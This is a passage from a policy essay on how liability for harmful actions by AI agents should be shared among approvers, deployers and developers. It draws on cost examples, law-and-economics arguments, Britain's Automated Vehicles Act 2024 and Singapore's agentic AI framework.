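The developer could instead add an automatic check, at a cost of $500 a year for this user. Her quick clicks let through 5.4 harmful actions, which cause $10,800 in damage. If the check prevents 80 percent of that damage, it saves $8,640.

| Arrangement | Time and safeguards per year | Damage per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading of every prompt | $15,000 | $2,400 | $17,400 |
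| Quick clicks | $1,000 | $10,800 | $11,800 |
| Quick clicks and an automatic check | $1,500 | $2,160 | $3,660 |
| An automatic check and no prompts | $500 | $2,400 | $2,900 |

On these figures, the developer should bear the loss because it can prevent most of the damage for a small fraction of the cost of careful reading. The figures are invented, but the conclusion also holds when the damage is larger. At the earlier figure of $5,000 per harmful action, careful reading would be worthwhile, but the automatic check would save slightly more for $500.

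The best argument for Calabresi's approach is that it prevents harm rather than just shifting its cost. But a court would have to estimate the price of safeguards that nobody has built, using information that the developer mostly holds. The approach can also seem unjust, because an approver who understood a warning and ignored it might owe nothing if the developer could have stopped her at little expense.

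### When prices or contracts would be enough

The programmer might get the automatic check whether she or the developer has to pay for the damage. If she has to pay for all of it, the check is worth up to $8,640 a year to her. The developer can provide it for $500, so both would gain if the developer charged her $1,000. If the developer has to pay, it will add the check to protect itself and raise its price.

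The economist Ronald Coase is known for arguing that if people can bargain without cost and know what they are bargaining about, they will find the cheapest solution whoever is liable at the start. Herbosch accepts part of this argument for deployers who choose an agent and suffer the harm themselves. If they were well informed, they would pick the tools that performed best, so developers would have to compete on performance.

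He doubts they can be so well informed, because a developer that cannot fully predict its agent cannot fully describe the risks. The programmer might think harmful actions are ten times rarer than they are. She would then value the check at $864 and still buy it for $500. But if she also expected other people to bear three-quarters of the damage, she would value it at only $216 and would not buy it.

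Contracts are more promising when a large company buys an agent for thousands of staff, because it can test the product and demand compensation for failures. They do not protect the electronics shop, which never dealt with the developer and so could not have asked for a safeguard. The law therefore matters most when the victim has no contract with the developer or the user cannot judge what she is buying.

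### When only the user can see the error

Now suppose that all six harmful actions look normal to software and are wrong only because the programmer meant something else. For example, the agent might confuse two clients with similar names and send a confidential draft to the wrong one. The developer would waste $500 on an automatic check that prevents none of the damage, and only the programmer could prevent it.

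Making her liable for every approval still would not work, because careful reading would cost $14,000 and save only $8,400. The developer has to request her approval less often. Its software may not be able to identify which client she meant, but it can classify sending a confidential document as an action where her intention matters.

If the developer shows her six such prompts a day, reading each one for 30 seconds costs her $750 a year. By reading them, she would stop four of the six harmful actions, as in the earlier example, and prevent $8,000 in damage. Making her liable for ignoring these prompts gives her a good reason to read them, which she may not do otherwise.

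The most efficient solution therefore needs both the programmer and the developer. It is reasonable for the programmer to bear some of the loss when she ignores one of six clear prompts, and for the developer to bear it when it hides the same prompt among 114 pointless ones.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Lawmakers could make deployers liable for their agents' acts, as employers are for their employees' acts. The restaurant company would then have to compensate the shop even if nobody at the company had been careless.

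The company benefits from the agent's work and decides what the agent does, so it is fair for the company to bear the risk. It also should not be able to reduce its liability by replacing a member of staff with software. The shop would know whom to sue and would not have to prove that the employee had done anything wrong, which would remove one reason to search her clicks for a mistake.

The comparison with employers is imperfect, because an employer normally pays only if the employee has broken a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. Herbosch considers the discussion of such liability for AI agents misplaced. Lawmakers could address the lack of a duty by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it. The cost to small deployers is harder to address, because they could lose $100,000 through a fault in software they had no means of inspecting. They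 would need a right to recover the money from the developer.

This rule also protects employees only if their employer cannot recover the money from them. It does not protect self-employed programmers, who are both deployer and approver. Herbosch would make deployers liable only for careless reliance on an agent, because strict liability is not flexible enough to reflect what each deployer knew.

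### Strict liability for developers, with insurance

The developer could instead be strictly liable for all the harm its agent causes, and insure itself against the cost. This goes further than the joint-liability rule that Nguyen and colleagues drew from their mock-juror study, because that rule still requires proof that the firm was careless.

A developer can improve the product for every user at once and spread the cost of accidents across all of them. Under strict liability, victims would not have to find out what went wrong inside the software, and the developer would have a reason to adopt safeguards that no court would have thought of. Herbosch thinks strict liability is probably right for highly complex uses, such as autonomous vehicles, and adds that it could encourage people to adopt agents because they would expect compensation if something went wrong.

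Strict liability also avoids a problem with judging developers by how careful they were. Kolt points out that if the law expected more skill from specialised agents than from general ones, large developers might refuse to build specialised ones. Smaller firms, with fewer resources to make agents safe, would then supply them for medicine or finance. Under strict liability, a developer could not lower the standard by calling its product general.

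Insurance encourages developers to make their agents safer only if the premium depends on safety. An insurer covering the programmer's agent should expect to pay $10,800 a year without the automatic check and $2,160 with it. If the insurer lowers the premium by that $8,640 difference, the developer saves more than the $500 it spends on the check. If the insurer charges all developers the same premium, the developer saves nothing by adding the check.

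The main drawback is that some useful agents might never reach the market. Herbosch gives the example of AI tools for drug research, which may help future patients but harm current ones through their errors. A developer that paid for all the errors and earned nothing from many of the benefits would invest too little. He suggests society could bear part of the cost through mandatory insurance or subsidies. He would also stop careless deployers from recovering their own losses from the developer.

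### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

Britain has combined several of these ideas in one law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the car or the road to be ready to intervene immediately. A car that needs a person to watch it fails the test, and that person remains an ordinary driver. The law therefore does not let a manufacturer sell a car as self-driving and then blame the person inside for not supervising it.

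While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". Under the part of the Act titled *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), she does not commit an offence that arises from the way the car drives. If it runs a red light and kills someone, she is not guilty of dangerous driving. This protection can continue briefly after she takes control. If a situation the car created then leads to an offence, she is guilty only if her own driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

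She keeps the duties she can reasonably perform. According to the transport department's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, she must hold a licence, stay sober and awake, and remain in her seat. She may take her eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen, but not her phone. She can still commit an offence by starting the self-driving feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, some parking offences, or cases where she deliberately tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it should not.

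#### The transition demand

When the car needs the person in the driving seat to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The demand must be perceptible to anyone who may lawfully drive, including people with disabilities, and must leave enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely during that time, alert the person again at the end, and respond safely if they still have not taken over. By contrast, Uber's test car in Tempe gave Rafaela Vasquez a fifth of a second to take control.

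Once the transition period ends, the user-in-charge loses her immunity even if she never touches the wheel. But she keeps it for an offence that results from the car not dealing safely with her failure to respond. If she produces enough evidence to raise that possibility, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. For the ordinary immunity, however, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, which she could hardly do without the car's records.

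The Act does not say how long the period must be. An international regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop if the driver has not taken over. Ten seconds is longer than the operator had in Tempe, but the operators Bainbridge described needed far longer to understand what a plant was doing, and someone who has been watching a film may also need longer. The transport department has asked for evidence on whether to set a minimum and whether different situations need different rules.

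#### The company behind the car

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. The entity must be of good repute, competent and financially sound. The transport department explains that the entity needs enough money to update the software throughout the car's life and to pay any penalties and redress. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits even one traffic infraction.

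Britain can excuse the person in the seat and still compensate the victim, because compensation comes from a separate law. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that an insurer must compensate the victim if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anybody was negligent, although her own carelessness can reduce the payment.

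#### How far Britain has got

Nobody has this immunity yet. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), only on 17 June 2026. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* said that officials would analyse the responses and that a consultation on the wider rules would follow around the turn of the year. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027.

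Some parts of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are taking effect sooner. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies that market a car as "self-driving" or "autonomous" will commit an offence unless the government has authorised the car, as Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) explains. British buyers will then be less likely to misunderstand what their cars can do, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* said George McGee did.

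Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed safety driver ready to intervene. According to Anthony Gold, the safety driver's presence appears to rule out the insurer's strict liability, because someone still has to monitor the car. A victim might then need to prove negligence, and the safety driver would be an obvious person to accuse. Until the government authorises cars that need no monitoring, London's safety drivers are in much the same position as Vasquez was.

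### What would carry over to AI agents

The most useful idea in the British law is that a company must choose whether a person has to supervise its agent. If the agent is good enough to do a task unsupervised, the user is not to blame for failing to supervise it. If a person has to supervise, the company must make that possible and must not advertise the agent as autonomous. Current product terms often let developers avoid this choice by selling an agent that works alone and making the user responsible for everything it does.

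The transition demand would carry over too, and in one respect more easily, since an agent, unlike a moving car, can usually wait for an answer. The approver would need an explanation of what the agent has done so far and why it has stopped. If she does not answer, the agent should do whatever is safest, which will usually mean leaving the data alone. But stopping can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through paying a company's suppliers leaves some of them unpaid, so the developer has to plan where it can stop.

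The authorisation itself is harder to copy. Driving is one activity, and people broadly agree on what a careful and competent driver does. An agent might edit a spreadsheet and then negotiate a lease, and no inspector could test it on everything. A regulator could authorise narrower tasks, such as refunding purchases under $100, but it would then face disputes about whether an action fell within the task. Such disputes are largely avoidable with cars, which can check their location and the weather.

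Immunity from prosecution would also do little for the restaurant employee, who is far more likely to lose her job than to face a criminal charge. She would need protection from dismissal and from her employer's claims against her. There is no compulsory insurance scheme for agents that could pay the shop while the companies argued about who was at fault.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and access before they deploy it, define when a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and give users the information and training they need. Under the framework, humans remain ultimately accountable.

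It has two advantages over the British law. Companies can follow it now, and it covers agents of every kind. It also combines human approval with limits on the agent's access, so a company that followed it would probably not have given an untrained employee's agent the password to a shared server.

The guidance is voluntary, and it neither compensates victims nor protects approvers. An employer could technically comply by naming an approver who had no real control. The guidance would protect approvers better if companies that followed it also had to publish how many planted errors their approvers caught.

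### Investigating without assigning blame

The British Act also creates inspectors to investigate accidents involving authorised cars. They can also investigate incidents that harmed nobody but could have. Their main purpose is to understand and reduce risks, and the Act states that it is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". They can demand information, search premises (usually with a warrant), and take away documents and equipment. Anyone who intentionally obstructs them can go to prison for up to two years.

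Investigators like these would be valuable for serious accidents involving agents. An employee is more likely to admit that she had stopped reading the prompts if the investigator is not deciding whether to punish her, and that may be what the developer most needs to know. The investigators could also choose what to investigate, whereas OpenAI set the limits of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

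No-blame investigation cannot replace the courts, because the shop still needs compensation and some people deserve punishment. It also does not guarantee that the public will blame the right people. Even the no-blame report on Tempe put Vasquez's inattention ahead of Uber's failures. A report on an incident involving an agent should give the design of the approval prompt the same prominence as the person's decision to approve.

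### Records of what the approver saw

Investigators and courts cannot judge an approval fairly without knowing what the approver saw on the screen. Kolt notes that developers can make agents record their own activities in detail, which no human worker does. But he warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The best evidence for judging the approver is therefore the approval prompt they were shown.

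A useful record would include the words on her screen, how long she had to answer, how many prompts she had already answered that day, and what information the developer's software had but did not show her. That last item could settle much of the argument about a misleading summary.

To investigate claims, British insurers will also need to know whether the system or a human was controlling the car, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share this information, but the government must specify the purpose, and sharing the information for an unauthorised purpose is a crime.

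Approvers need limits on how logs of their work are used. A log that shows how many seconds an employee spent on each approval prompt could help her prove that her quota was impossible, but her employer could also use it to punish her for being slow. Lawmakers could restrict the use of such logs to safety work and legal claims. They should also require that the approver get a copy, since otherwise only the companies that might want to blame her would have the evidence.

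### When an approver could fairly be held liable

None of this means that approvers should never pay. It is fair to hold one liable for a harmful action if all of these conditions were met:

- Checking the action was clearly her job, and she had the training to do it. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight does not arise incidentally and that an organisation has to assign it explicitly.
- The prompt described the action accurately in terms she could understand, including whom it would affect and whether anyone could undo it.
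- She had enough time, and few enough other prompts, that people with similar training usually catch such an error.
- She could refuse without being punished for it, and refusing would have prevented the harm or reduced it.
- She took less care than a reasonable person in her position would have taken.

The company that relies on her approval should have to prove the first four conditions, because it designed the job and holds the records. If it has never tested whether its staff can catch such errors, it will struggle to prove the third condition, so it has a reason to run the test.

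The restaurant employee would not be liable, since she had no training and could not understand the command. A database engineer would probably be liable if they had ten minutes and a plain warning that the command would permanently delete another firm's orders. An untrained employee who understood what the agent was about to do and let it go ahead to hurt the shop would probably be liable too, since people don't need training to know they shouldn't cause harm deliberately. If a person turned on automatic approval, the same conditions should apply to that earlier decision, including whether the developer had explained what the agent would be able to do.

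These conditions would excuse some careless people, because a company may have lost its records or a test may have been badly run. That would be a serious objection if it left the shop unpaid. The conditions should therefore determine how the approver, the deployer and the developer share the loss, not whether the victim receives compensation.

Even a liable approver should not always pay the full amount. An engineer on an ordinary salary could spend decades paying for one careless click, while her employer could have insured against the loss. It would be more proportionate for the employer to pay the shop and discipline her, and for her to face a claim only if she was reckless or meant to cause harm.

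### Careless users and expensive agents

Users relieved of liability might stop paying attention, and this worry is justified in the case where only the programmer can see the error. She could save $750 worth of time by ignoring the six selected prompts and cause $8,000 in damage that somebody else would pay for. The conditions above would keep her liable in that case. An insurer could also make her pay the first few hundred dollars of any loss she could have prevented, as car insurers do.

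Inattention matters much less when software does most of the checking. If the automatic check is in place and the programmer stops making her quick clicks, the damage rises by $240 a year, from $2,160 to $2,400, but she saves $1,000 worth of time. A rule that forced her to keep clicking would therefore cause a net loss of $760 a year.

The other worry is that liable developers will charge too much for agents or stop offering them. If this developer installed the check and paid for all the remaining damage, it would spend $2,660 a year on a user whose agent takes 30,000 actions, or about nine cents an action, plus the insurer's costs. The agent's price would rise, but its total cost to everyone would fall, because users and victims were losing $10,800 a year without the check.

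That answer is weaker for rare disasters, which one small developer could not pay for and an insurer might refuse to cover. Lawmakers could cap the liability or create a shared fund, but either would weaken the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. The answer is also weaker for a volunteer who publishes an agent for free and so has no price to raise. In that case, the company that sells or hosts the agent would be a better choice to hold liable, since it earns money from the agent and can buy insurance.
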